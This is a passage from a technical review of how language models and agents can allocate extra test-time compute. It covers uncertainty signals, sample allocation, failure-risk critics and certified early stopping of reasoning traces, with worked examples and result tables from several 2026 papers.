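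Correcting the estimate after the monitor raises an alarm also takes labels. If only the success rate has changed, the developer can correct for it by measuring the new accuracy, which takes about 385 labels to get within 5 points when accuracy is around 50%. If the signal's meaning has changed, the developer has to refit the calibration. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), which updates safety classifiers using audits of 300 to 1,200 labels, suggests reconsidering its fitting method when there are fewer than about 100 examples or 15 cases of the rarer outcome. If only 5% of answers are wrong, finding 15 errors takes about 300 labels. Errors that cancel out across subgroups take the most labels to correct, because the developer needs enough from every subgroup, and a monitor that tracks only the overall average won't raise an alarm for them.

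## Why a high failure risk does not always justify more compute

Even an accurate failure-risk estimate does not tell a system where to spend more compute. That depends on the value of further computation, which is the expected improvement in the outcome from spending more, compared with stopping now. Let q₀ be the probability that the current answer is right, and q₁ the probability that the answer will be right after the extra compute. If only accuracy matters, the value is

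V = q₁ − q₀,

while the failure risk is 1 − q₀. The two can rank questions in opposite orders, as in this invented example.

| Question | Right now | Right after extra samples | Failure risk | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| B | 10% | 12% | 0.90 | 0.02 |

If the system can draw extra samples for only one question, it gains 15 times as much by choosing A, but a ranking by failure risk puts B first. Better calibration would not change the ranking, because both risks are already exact.

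Failure risk limits how much extra compute can help. Since q₁ cannot exceed 1, extra compute on an answer with a 3% failure risk can raise the probability of a correct answer by at most 3 percentage points. A low risk is therefore a good reason to stop, but a high risk means only that there is room for improvement.

As with the choice between answering and review, a calibrated failure risk is enough to decide whether to abstain once the losses are known. If a wrong answer has a loss of 10 and abstaining has a loss of 4, the system should abstain when the failure risk is above 0.4. Without further samples, it should therefore abstain on both questions.

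Whether the system should draw the samples first depends on how much they would lower its expected loss, not just on the current risks. With the samples, A's risk falls to 0.20 and answering has an expected loss of 2 instead of 4, so they are worth drawing if the extra compute counts for less than 2 units of loss. B's risk falls only to 0.88, so the system would still abstain. Samples for B could help only if they also let the system recognize when its answer was right, and even perfect recognition would lower the expected loss by only 0.12 × 4 = 0.48.

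### When the same signal changes direction

Many methods for allocating compute assume that extra compute helps more when the model is less certain. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on agents in six environments. In HotpotQA and FEVER, the agent searches Wikipedia to answer questions or check claims. The other four are a simulated online store (WebShop), programming problems (APPS), text games about household tasks (TWExpress) and a Minecraft-style crafting task (Plancraft).

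In four of the environments, the extra compute is a short search before the agent acts. For each of five candidate actions, the system runs five three-step rollouts (simulated continuations), then chooses the action with the highest average score from the environment. On APPS, it writes three programs and runs the first that passes the tests. On WebShop, it tries three complete sequences of actions and keeps the best. The value of the search is the expected final outcome with the search minus the expected final outcome with the agent's original choice.

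The table gives the rank correlation between token entropy and this value. A positive number means the search helped more when the model was less certain. A dash marks cases where the data varied too little to calculate a meaningful correlation.

| Environment | Qwen3-4B | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | −0.33 | +0.18 | −0.35 |
| FEVER | −0.12 | −0.16 | +0.43 |
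| WebShop | +0.13 | +0.34 | +0.29 |
| APPS | +0.32 | −0.02 | −0.25 |
| TWExpress | −0.29 | – | – |
| Plancraft | −0.02 | – | −0.18 |

On FEVER, the correlation was −0.16 with Phi and +0.43 with Llama. WebShop was the only environment where all three models had a clear correlation in the same direction. A developer therefore can't assume that the direction found with one model holds for another.

Li and colleagues trained a rule that decides when Qwen3-4B should search, then reversed the sign of every weight in the rule to measure how much getting the direction wrong lowers the success rate. The table shows success rates in percent.

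| Environment | Never search | Trained rule | Reversed rule | Always search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEVER | 37.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 | 59.8 |
| HotpotQA | 49.0 | 95.2 | 58.2 | 97.0 |
| WebShop | 7.2 | 43.8 | 20.6 | 43.0 |
| APPS | 60.5 | 73.0 | 70.5 | 79.5 |
| TWExpress | 67.5 | 99.0 | 96.2 | 99.3 |
| Plancraft | 29.8 | 23.3 | 20.5 | 22.8 |

Reversing the rule cost 23 to 37 points in the first three environments and less than 3 in the others. The paper describes a reversed rule as worse than doing nothing, but that was true only on FEVER and Plancraft. On HotpotQA and WebShop, the reversed rule still beat never searching, so much of the loss there may come from skipping useful searches. The experiment also reversed every feature in the rule, so it doesn't isolate the cost of misreading entropy. (The paper gives the result of always searching on FEVER as 59.8% in one place and 99.8%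 in another.)

### Why uncertainty can point either way

Li and colleagues explain the reversals by supposing that each environment mixes two kinds of state. In some states, the agent lacks information or has misread the situation, and searching from the same bad position can't fix that. The more uncertain the agent is in these states, the less the search helps. In other states, the agent has several workable options, and high uncertainty means there are more worthwhile alternatives to compare.

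If H is the entropy, the model sets the value of the search at −αH in the first kind of state and +βH in the second, plus noise, where α and β are positive. When a fraction p of states are of the first kind, the overall relationship has a slope of roughly

β − (α + β)p,

which changes sign at p = β/(α + β). If α and β are equal, this happens when half the states lack information. The fraction depends on the model as well as the task, because a model that already knows a fact doesn't need to find it. This would explain why a change of model can reverse the correlation.

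The same assumptions lead to a proof that no rule based only on uncertainty can be beneficial everywhere. Two states can have the same entropy even though the search helps in one and hurts in the other. A rule that sees only entropy must treat both alike, however complicated its formula is. Let g(H) be 1 if the rule calls for a search and 0 if it does not. Leaving out the noise, the average gain is

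−αp × E₁[g(H)H] + β(1 − p) × E₂[g(H)H],

where E₁ and E₂ are averages over the two kinds of state. If the rule sometimes searches in both kinds, both averages are positive. The gain is then positive when p is near 0 and negative when p is near 1, so the rule must fail in some environments.

The proof assumes that both kinds of state exist. It doesn't exclude a rule that uses entropy alone in a single environment, after learning which direction applies there. Such a rule would still make mistakes on one kind of state, but it could help on average.

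Support for the explanation is mixed. When Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B the relevant evidence at the start of each HotpotQA question, the correlation between entropy and value rose from −0.04 to +0.31, as they predicted. Restricting the available evidence should have lowered the correlation, but it also rose, to +0.12. The starting value of −0.04 is also far from the −0.33 in the main comparison, which used the same model and benchmark, so the size of these correlations is uncertain.

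### Learning the value from paired runs

DIAL (Direction-Informed Adaptive Learning) measures the value of searching directly. It starts with 50 practice episodes for each combination of model and environment, and at each step a coin flip decides whether to search. After a search, the system tries both the action that the search found and the agent's original choice from the same starting state, then records whether the first scored higher. The decision is random because data collected only at uncertain steps can't show whether searching helps at confident ones.

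A logistic regression then learns which features predict a benefit from searching. The candidate features include the step number, token entropy, the number of available actions and several features proposed by a language model. A penalty on the weights removes most of the uninformative ones. The step number was the best single predictor in four of the six environments. Once trained, the regression needs no extra model calls to decide whether to search.

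In 16 of the 18 combinations, DIAL had a higher success rate than all six comparison methods, which assumed a fixed direction or used a fixed budget. With Qwen3-4B on WebShop, DIAL succeeded slightly more often than always searching did, and it used 2.5 times the tokens of the plain agent, while always searching used 5.6 times. These token counts exclude the practice episodes.

On Plancraft, however, DIAL reduced success from 29.8% to 23.3%, so the agent would have done better without any searches. One possible cause is the labels, which are 1 if the search found a better action and 0 otherwise. A harmful search gets the same label as a useless one, so the rule can't learn to tell them apart. A developer could instead record the signed difference in outcome and test never searching as one of the options.

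### How far this applies to single questions

Li and colleagues did not test the reversal on ordinary reasoning questions. They say that uncertainty has a consistent direction on reasoning benchmarks because the tasks are similar, but add that nobody has tested this assumption. Their searches also choose actions using the environment's reward, whereas a system that answers a mathematics question usually has no such reward and has to rely on a vote or a verifier.

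Extra computation can have negative value for language models too. Classical theories treat the value of computation, before subtracting the resources it uses, as never negative, because a decision maker can ignore an unhelpful result. An agent that always follows its search can't ignore the result, and neither can a system that always returns the majority answer. On GPQA Diamond, Bahuguna found that voting made a right answer less likely on more than half the problems for both of his models.

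Paired data is easier to collect for single questions than for agents. A developer can sample 16 answers to each labeled question, then check whether the majority answer is correct among the first four and among all 16. Any signal from the first four can then be used to predict whether the extra 12 samples help, hurt or make no difference.

### Allocating a fixed number of samples

Direct evidence on single questions more strongly supports using uncertainty to allocate samples, provided that the rule doesn't simply send the most samples to the riskiest questions. Park and colleagues' sample-count rule does give more samples to questions with lower success probabilities, because it is designed to give every question the same chance of success. With a fixed total budget, the goal is instead to gain as much as possible from each sample.

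Nguyen (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning*, starts from the chance that the next sample will be the first right one. If each sample is right with probability p, this chance after m samples is

p(1 − p)ᵐ,

which is largest when p = 1/(m + 1).

| Success probability per sample | Gain from the next sample after 2 | Gain from the next sample after 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
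| 0.02 | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| 0.10 | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| 0.33 | 14.8% | 0.6% |
| 0.50 | 12.5% | 0.05% |
| 0.90 | 0.9% | Less than 0.01% |

After two samples, the gain is almost eight times as large for a question of intermediate difficulty as for one the model almost never solves. The formula counts a question as solved if any sample is right, so it overstates the benefit for a majority vote, where a more common wrong answer can still be selected.

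In practice, the method draws two samples per question and estimates p from whether they agree. It stops sampling the questions where they agree and divides the remaining budget evenly among the rest. With 100 questions, a budget of 400 samples and 40 disagreements, each of those 40 questions gets five more samples, for a total of seven.

This used an average of four samples per question and raised accuracy by 2.3 points over giving every question four samples. The 2.3-point gain is an average across five benchmarks and five models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. The next table shows where the gains came from for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500.

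| Difficulty level | Average samples | Accuracy, equal allocation | Accuracy, uncertainty-aware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (easiest) | 2.5 | 82.2% | 81.4% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 76.3% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 74.3% | 75.2% |
| 4 | 4.2 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| 5 (hardest) | 5.6 | 47.5% | 48.8% |

The hardest problems received the most extra samples, but the gain was larger at level 4. For the two weaker models tested the same way, the gain was largest at level 2. Nguyen attributes this to hard problems where the right answer never appears among the samples. Disagreement between two samples therefore identifies questions where the result might improve, but it doesn't separate questions of intermediate difficulty from hopeless ones.

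The advantage also depends on the budget. At an average of 16 samples per question, no setting showed a statistically significant gain. On the two largest models, a simpler method that samples each question until the answers agree enough did slightly better even at four samples (66.4% and 73.5%, compared with 66.2% and 73.1%). However, Nguyen tuned that method's stopping threshold separately for each dataset to match the average budget.

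### Deciding from one finished trace

A system can also decide after a single attempt whether to sample again. In *Learning When to Sample*, Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small recurrent network to predict from a finished trace whether its answer is right. The network reads 32 features per sentence, including the probability that the model would give each answer option at that point, token entropy, recent changes in confidence, and counts of hedging words. If the predicted probability exceeds a threshold, the system returns the answer. Otherwise, it samples more traces and takes a vote.

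They trained the network on medical exam questions and tested it on four multiple-choice benchmarks, resetting only the threshold for each. The method used 71.7% fewer tokens than always voting among ten traces, and its accuracy was 0.41 points lower (±0.58). Compared with voting that stops once enough traces agree, it used 36.6% fewer tokens and its accuracy was 0.31 points lower (±0.58).

This method predicts the risk of failure, not the benefit of more computation. It still saves a lot of computation by drawing fewer samples when an answer is probably right and more samples would add little. However, it also uses tokens on high-risk questions where more samples won't correct the answer.

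Xiong and colleagues used 500 labeled questions per benchmark to choose the threshold that saved the most tokens while keeping validation accuracy within half a point of the best. For gpt-oss-20b, the threshold ranged from 0.20 on MathQA to 0.80 on MMLU. At 0.20, the system could accept even very doubtful answers on MathQA with almost no loss of accuracy, which suggests that voting rarely corrected them. No baseline skipped the vote at random as often as the method did, so the results don't show how much of the saving required a good predictor. The method also needs token probabilities and a finished trace.

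### Signals that track difficulty but not benefit

Knowing that a question is hard is not enough to tell which kind of extra compute will help. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured a question's difficulty by the share of other models that got it wrong. On two mathematics benchmarks, difficulty had a rank correlation of about 0.51 with semantic entropy, 0.49 to 0.57 with solution length, and 0.53 to 0.56 with inconsistency among answers to seven rewordings of the question. Its correlation with mean token entropy was only 0.24 to 0.26.

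These signals carried information about difficulty even among questions the model answered correctly. Agreement can therefore be low on a hard question that the model got right, and drawing more samples for that question can only keep the right answer or replace it with a wrong one.

The researchers then compared two smaller models with GPT-5.4 on 200 questions, divided by difficulty.

| Difficulty | Questions | Smaller models' average | GPT-5.4 | Gain from switching |
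| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardest | 33 | 0.0% | 33.3% | +33.3 points |
| Hard | 35 | 22.9% | 68.6% | +45.7 points |
| Easy | 37 | 60.8% | 91.9% | +31.1 points |
| Easiest | 95 | 100.0% | 93.7% | −6.3 points |

Switching to the stronger model helped most on the second-hardest group of questions and slightly hurt on the easiest. Bao and colleagues therefore tested a rule that sends a question to a stronger model only if consistency across rewordings of the question is in a middle range. With budgets of 10% and 20% of questions, the rule beat the best alternative by 0.3 points at both budgets for Qwen3-8B, and by 0.7 and 4.4 points for Phi-4. The test had 280 questions, so a gain of 0.3 points is about one question. Random selection was the best alternative in three of the four comparisons, so the other signals helped little. Measuring consistency also takes seven extra attempts by the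 smaller model.

A second experiment kept the same model and changed how it reasoned. After one ordinary attempt, an adaptive policy used token entropy, probability margins and solution length to decide whether to stay with ordinary reasoning, have the model review its work, or break the problem into parts. The policy did not beat the fixed strategies. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 85.58% with the policy, 85.83% with ordinary reasoning on every question, and 86.67% with review on every question. Phi-4's accuracy was 72.83% with the policy and 72.92% with ordinary reasoning.

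The differences are small, and the policy used solution length but not semantic entropy or inconsistency among rewordings, which also tracked difficulty well. But even a perfect measure of difficulty might not have been enough, because the policy had to predict which method would correct a particular error. Its thresholds would have to reflect measured differences between the methods on similar questions.

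### Predicting failure and preventing it

Intervening in an unfinished agent run can do more damage than wasting a sample, because it may cause a run that would have succeeded to fail. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic model to predict whether a run would fail, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks. When the predicted probability of failure was above 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning.

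The table gives success rates on HotpotQA and on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. For each agent model, it shows the best of four versions of the intervention (undoing or warning, each with or without recalibrated scores).

| Agent model | HotpotQA, no intervention | HotpotQA, best intervention | ALFWorld, no intervention | ALFWorld, best intervention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
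| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 16.1% | 16.6% |

On HotpotQA, the best intervention lowered MiniMax's success rate by about 26 points, made no difference for GLM and slightly hurt Qwen. All three models gained on ALFWorld, but only Qwen's gain of 2.8 points was statistically significant. Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent often already had the right answer. With Qwen on HotpotQA, intervening just as often but at random moments gave a success rate of 49%, compared with 51% when the critic chose the moments, so the intervention itself was the main problem.

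Vasudev and colleagues express the tradeoff using the failure rate p without intervention, the share r of failing runs that the intervention rescues, and the share d of successful runs that it ruins. The change in the success rate is

pr − (1 − p)d,

which is positive only when p > d/(r + d). This is the value of the intervention, averaged over tasks. The critic's accuracy affects it only through r and d, which also depend on how the agent reacts to being corrected.

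A developer can estimate all three quantities by running a small set of tasks with and without the intervention. In a pilot with 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen's failure rate was about 89%, r was 12% and d was 56%. These values of r and d give a threshold of 82%, which is below the failure rate, so the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 points. The full test of 202 tasks also showed a gain, but of a different size. The estimate of d was imprecise because the pilot had so few successes, and the researchers recommend intervening only when the failure rate exceeds the threshold by a safety margin.

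Recalibrating the critic reduced its calibration error for Qwen and GLM, but on ALFWorld it also made interventions too rare, so the uncalibrated scores worked better. On HotpotQA, even with perfect prediction, undoing actions only in runs that would otherwise fail would add just 4.0 to 7.7 points, while running each task twice and always choosing the better result would add 6.7 to 11.0. Extra compute can therefore be more useful for a second run than for intervening in the first.

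### Hard tasks and bad runs

A high predicted risk of failure can also come from the task rather than the run. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) distinguishes three causes of failure in coding agents. The system should stop or ask a person if the issue is too hard, and switch to a stronger model if the current one is weak. A retry makes sense only if the model can usually solve the issue but something went wrong in this run.

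An example with invented numbers shows why a high failure risk does not always justify more compute. Half the issues are easy and half are hard, and an agent succeeds on 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. In 100 runs, it fails on 45 hard issues and five easy ones. A predictor that flags every hard issue has an AUROC of 0.90. Retrying the 45 flagged failures would fix 4.5 on average, and so would retrying the five unflagged ones, so a retry is nine times as likely to succeed on an unflagged failure.

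Real predictors behaved similarly on 3,492 runs from seven recent models. A difficulty score based on how often other models failed an issue had an AUROC of 0.92, although it used no information from the run itself. Predictors that used the first 20 steps of the run reached only 0.62 to 0.63, and adding them to information about the issue and the model made no meaningful difference. But in a separate set of repeated runs by older models, differences between runs accounted for 42% of the variation in outcomes. Retrying could therefore fix many failures, but these predictors don't identify which ones.

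In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) estimated how good a predictor would have to be to make stopping weak runs worthwhile. They replayed recorded runs by a coding model under fixed token budgets, using simulated predictors of different quality. After five turns, a predictor needed an AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93 for distinguishing successful from failed runs of the same task. Real early predictors reached only 0.50 to 0.55.

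Information about the tasks was much more useful for allocating compute. An unattempted task has no answer to improve, so the value of a run is its chance of success. The researchers ranked 500 software tasks by another model's success rate divided by the average number of tokens used, which puts likely successes first and the riskiest tasks last. With a budget of two million tokens, following this ranking solved an average of 166.6 tasks, compared with 53.0 when the system took all the tasks in turn. The token counts came from the recorded runs, so a developer with new tasks would have to estimate them and might gain less.

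## Stopping a trace early within a set limit on lost answers

A system can also save compute by stopping a single trace once its provisional answer seems settled. Stopping early will sometimes give a wrong answer where full reasoning would have reached the right one. With enough labeled questions and a statistical test, a developer can limit how often that happens, even without a calibrated estimate of failure risk.

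### Provisional answers and what they cost

To get a provisional answer, the system cuts off the trace, adds the marker that ends the reasoning, and has the model complete the words "Final answer:". Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, did this on a copy of the trace, so the original could continue if the system did not stop it. They ended each provisional answer at its first line break or after 48 tokens.

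In one example, Qwen3-32B has to find Allen's age in ten years, given that Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162. The full trace took 1,060 tokens.

| Reasoning tokens so far | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provisional answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The right answer is 109 (Allen is 99 now). The model had reached this answer after 512 tokens, and the second half of the trace confirmed it.

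Each provisional answer took four or five tokens, so a rule that interrupts at every point in the table and stops at 512 generates about 536 tokens, compared with 1,065 for full reasoning and its answer. If the serving software keeps its cached work on the earlier tokens, the interruptions add only the tokens in the provisional answers. Otherwise, the system has to resend the question and the reasoning so far for each provisional answer and each time it resumes the trace.

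Suppose the question takes 50 tokens. The five interruptions and four resumptions then resend 2,498 tokens. If an input token costs a quarter as much as an output token, this adds the equivalent of 625 output tokens and brings the total to about 1,160, so stopping halfway would cost more than finishing. With a 90% discount for cached input, the total is about 600.

A static budget, a fixed token limit for every question, needs at most one interruption. With a 512-token limit, this question would cost about 660 at the full input price.

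Neither method works on the closed models that hide their raw traces and don't accept prefilled replies.

### What counts as a lost answer

The lost-answer risk of a stopping rule is the share of all questions that full reasoning gets right and the rule gets wrong. Let F be 1 if full reasoning is right and C be 1 if the rule's answer is right. The risk is then

R = P(F = 1, C = 0).

As in the fence example, stopping early can also preserve right answers that the full trace would have lost. These can offset some of the losses, so if R is at most 5%, accuracy falls by at most 5 percentage points.

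The limit is a percentage of all questions, including those the model would get wrong anyway. If full reasoning gets 60% of questions right, losing the right answer on 5% of all questions means losing one in twelve of the right answers.

### Learn-then-Test, step by step

Learn-then-Test is a general method for choosing a setting, such as a stopping threshold, so that a risk stays below a limit α with a stated confidence. Here α is 5% and the confidence is 95%.

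1. List the candidate thresholds from the most cautious to the least, before looking at any calibration labels. For static budgets, the order runs from the longest to the shortest.
2. Apply the first candidate to n calibration questions and count the lost answers, k.
3. Calculate the p-value, P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k). This is the chance of losing k or fewer answers if each question were lost independently with probability α.
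4. If the p-value is at most 0.05, certify the candidate and test the next one. Stop at the first candidate that fails.
5. Use whichever certified candidate costs least, or full reasoning if none is cheaper.

With no losses in n calibration questions, the p-value is 0.95ⁿ. This is 0.0510 for 58 questions and 0.0485 for 59, so certifying the 5% limit takes at least 59 questions. With a larger calibration set, the limit can be certified despite some losses.

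| Calibration questions | Most losses allowed | Share lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 59 | 0 | 0% |
| 99 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 250 | 6 | 2.4% |
| 500 | 16 | 3.2% |

Suppose static budgets of 8,192, 6,144, 4,096 and 3,072 tokens lose 1, 3, 6 and 9 of 250 answers, respectively. The first three pass and 3,072 fails, so 4,096 is the shortest certified budget. A budget of 2,048 would not be certified even if it lost only six answers, because testing stops at the first failure.

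Stopping at the first failure lets a developer try many thresholds without increasing the chance of a mistake. The procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if it first certifies the earliest unsafe one in the list, which happens at most 5% of the time. Dividing the 5% among all the thresholds is also valid, but when Dong and colleagues did this, the average saving of their trained rule fell from 22.7% to 13.8%. Replacing the exact binomial test with a cruder bound, Hoeffding's inequality, reduced the saving to 0.9%.

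The guarantee requires that the calibration questions and the later ones are independent draws from the same distribution.

Conformal risk control is a related method with a weaker guarantee. It limits the risk averaged over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, so an individual set can yield a threshold whose risk exceeds the limit. When each question's loss is 0 or 1 and never falls as the threshold loosens, the method accepts a threshold with k losses on n calibration questions if (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, where α is the risk limit. At a 5% limit, 19 questions with no losses are enough, and 250 questions allow 11 losses instead of 6.

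Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, used conformal risk control to decide which finished answers to withhold from a model working under a hard token cap. With a cap of about 4,000 tokens, a trained version of Qwen3-8B gave wrong answers to 30.3% of Omni-MATH problems. Withholding doubtful answers cut this to 5.8% of all problems, within the target of 6.5%. But the system then answered only about 22% of the problems, so roughly a quarter of the answers it gave were still wrong.

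### Why the score does not have to be calibrated

Learn-then-Test chooses the threshold by counting lost answers, so the score doesn't have to be an accurate probability. If a score of 0.9 corresponds to a true probability of 0.6, the certified threshold will be higher. Rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves the possible stopping points and their losses the same. Even a random score would give a valid guarantee, but only thresholds that almost never stop a trace would pass the test.

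A better score saves more tokens within the same limit. If the limit is six lost answers among 250 questions, a good score might allow 150 early stops before a seventh answer is lost, while a poor score might lead to the seventh loss after 40.

The guarantee says nothing about any particular answer, so decisions about human review still need a calibrated failure risk.

### A trained rule compared with a static budget

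Dong and colleagues tested whether a trained stopping rule saves more than a static budget certified to the same limit. They used Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and two smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The five benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH-500, MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and AQuA, a set of multiple-choice word problems. They did not run every model on every benchmark, which left 15 settings.

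The trained rule asks for a provisional answer at up to 14 checkpoints between 0 and 12,288 tokens. At each one, a logistic regression predicts from eight features whether it is safe to stop:

- the logarithm of the number of tokens so far, and the number of the checkpoint
- the average log-probability and average entropy of the provisional answer's tokens
- whether the answer repeats the previous one, how many times in a row it has appeared, and its share of all provisional answers so far
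- how often the reasoning contains words that signal backtracking, such as "wait".

The researchers also tested four rules that each use a single signal: confidence in the provisional answer, its entropy, a jump in confidence, or a run of identical answers. Published stopping methods use similar signals, but these were new versions tested under a common protocol, so the results can't be used to rank the original systems. The table shows the average saving in generated tokens over 50 random divisions into calibration and test questions, with a 5% limit on lost answers and without counting resent text.

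| Benchmark and model | Static budget | Best certified single-signal rule | Trained rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 34.1% | 19.8% | 45.7% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 38.5% | 50.6% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 13.7% | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-32B | 18.3% | 10.2% | 28.7% |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-8B | 31.1% | 16.6% | 26.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B | 33.4% | 25.6% | 19.2% |
| MMLU-Pro, R1-Qwen-7B | 24.2% | 12.8% | 19.8% |
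| MMLU-Pro, R1-Llama-8B | 30.2% | 16.5% | 23.9% |
| GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-32B | 4.7% | 6.1% | 19.2% |

On GSM8K and MATH-500 with the Qwen3 models, the trained rule saved 10.4 to 17.0 percentage points more than the static budget, but its accuracy was 2.4 to 2.9 points below that of full reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, it saved 4.4 to 14.3 points less than the static budget. Across all 15 settings, the trained rule saved an average of 22.7% and the static budget 20.5%.

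The four single-signal rules, certified together, saved less than the static budget in 13 of the 15 settings. A single signal sometimes indicates high confidence in a wrong answer that full reasoning would have corrected. To stay within the 5% limit, such a rule needs a cautious threshold, which stops few traces early. Comparing such a rule only with full reasoning can therefore hide the fact that a simple token limit would save as much.

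The static budget does well on MMLU-Pro because full reasoning gets 18% to 41% of the questions wrong, depending on the model. Stopping early on those questions can't lose a correct answer, and the budget stops every trace that exceeds it. GPQA Diamond has just as many such questions, but its correct answers take longer to reach. For one in ten of the questions that the Qwen3 models eventually get right, the answer settles only after about 5,800 to 7,500 tokens, so no short budget passes the test.

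Some of these differences are unstable. When the researchers sampled new traces for Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro, the trained rule ranged from 5.2 points behind the static budget to 3.4 points ahead. Raising the limit from 5% to 20% also changed which choice was better in eight of the 15 settings.

A developer who doesn't know which kind of rule will save more can certify both, each with half of the 5% chance of error, and use the one that saves more. This saved an average of 23.7%. It did badly only on GPQA Diamond with Qwen3-32B, where it saved 7.6%, compared with 19.2% for the trained rule alone. That setting had only 99 calibration questions, and one lost answer among 99 gives a p-value of 0.039, which passes at 0.05 but not at 0.025.

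Training a model to reason less can save more tokens than stopping its traces early, but without a certified limit on lost answers. AdaptThink, a fine-tuned version of R1-Qwen-7B, used 56.3% fewer tokens than its base model on MATH-500 with no loss of accuracy, while the best certified rule on the base model saved 24.9%. On MMLU-Pro, however, AdaptThink got wrong 9.5% of the questions that its base model got right.

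### Predicting whether stopping is safe

Dong and colleagues trained their stopping rule to predict whether stopping would avoid losing a correct answer, rather than whether the provisional answer is correct. The two labels differ when the provisional answer and the answer from full reasoning are both wrong. Stopping is then safe because there is no correct answer to lose.

With the correctness label, the rule saved 3.6 to 9.7 points less on mathematics with Qwen3. On MMLU-Pro, it fell 11.3 to 22.6 points short of the static budget. However, the correctness label gave larger savings in three of the 15 settings.

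A score trained this way can be close to 1 either because the answer is almost certainly right or because the model wouldn't get the question right even if it kept reasoning, so it doesn't measure confidence in the answer. A user who sees only the returned answer can't tell which reason applies.

### The price of interruptions and labels

The trained rule's advantage depends on what the provider charges for resent text. The next table shows savings for Qwen3-32B at three input prices, each given as a fraction of the output price. These savings account for the cost of resending.

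| Input price | GSM8K, static | GSM8K, trained | MMLU-Pro, static | MMLU-Pro, trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (cached work reused) | 33.6% | 50.6% | 33.4% | 19.2% |
| 0.025 (discounted) | 32.6% | 44.5% | 32.6% | 5.3% |
| 0.25 (full price) | 23.6% | 0% | 25.5% | 0% |

At the full price, every certified threshold with 14 checkpoints cost more than full reasoning, so the system fell back to the latter. In the four settings with Qwen3 on mathematics, the trained rule lost its advantage over the static budget at prices between 0.026 and 0.079. Interrupting less often helps. Reducing the number of checkpoints to four raised the break-even price for Qwen3-32B on GSM8K from 0.079 to 0.34, though it gave the rule fewer chances to stop early.

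Resending is much less of a concern for a developer who hosts the model. In a test with Qwen3-8B, average response time fell in proportion to the number of generated tokens. Even with caching switched off, the rule with 14 checkpoints took at most 4% longer per generated token than full reasoning.

The trained rule also used up to 500 labeled questions for fitting, in addition to the calibration set that both methods need. With only 50 training questions, its lead shrank from 17.0 points to 15.0 for Qwen3-32B on GSM8K, but from 11.5 to 4.3 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. In the settings where the trained rule led, it took roughly 2,200 to 5,200 requests for the token savings to offset the tokens spent collecting the full training set. This excludes the cost of finding the correct answers, which can be larger if people have to write them.

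### Moving a rule to another task

To test whether a certified limit holds on other questions, Dong and colleagues applied each rule, unchanged, to other benchmarks with the same model, which gave 44 pairs. The static budget and the trained rule each exceeded the 5% limit in 18 pairs. At worst, the static budget lost 50.8% of the questions and the trained rule lost 45.0%.

The main risk is calibrating on a task with short traces and then moving to one with longer traces. In that direction, the static budget broke the limit in 17 of 22 pairs and the trained rule in 16. For Qwen3-8B, moving from GSM8K to MATH-500 raised the loss to about 22% with either method. When the calibration task had the longer traces, both methods rarely broke the limit but stopped later than necessary. The static budget saved 6.7% on average, compared with the 24.3% it would have saved if calibrated on the new task.

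Recalibrating on the new task brought the average loss below 5% in all 44 pairs. With the Qwen3 models, the trained rule saved 23.1% with its old classifier and a new threshold, compared with 21.1% for the static budget. Retraining the classifier raised the saving to 28.2%. With the two smaller models, the static budget remained better even after retraining.

Stopping a trace early leaves no record of the answer the model would have reached. To detect lost answers, the developer has to let the model finish its reasoning on a sample of questions with known answers, then compare its final answers with its answers at the early stopping point.

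### Thought Calibration

In *Thought calibration*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also set their threshold with Learn-then-Test, but their rule uses the model's hidden states and needs no provisional answers until it stops the trace. They trained small linear classifiers to predict whether the current answer is right, whether it matches the answer full reasoning would give, and whether the latest step attempts an answer without adding anything new.

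One advantage of predicting a match is that a developer can label the data without an answer key. Limiting the share of changed answers would also limit the share of lost ones, because stopping early can lose an answer only by changing it. But the loss in the paper's formula is the gap between the classifier's output and the true label, so a limit on that loss doesn't translate directly into a limit on the share of lost answers.

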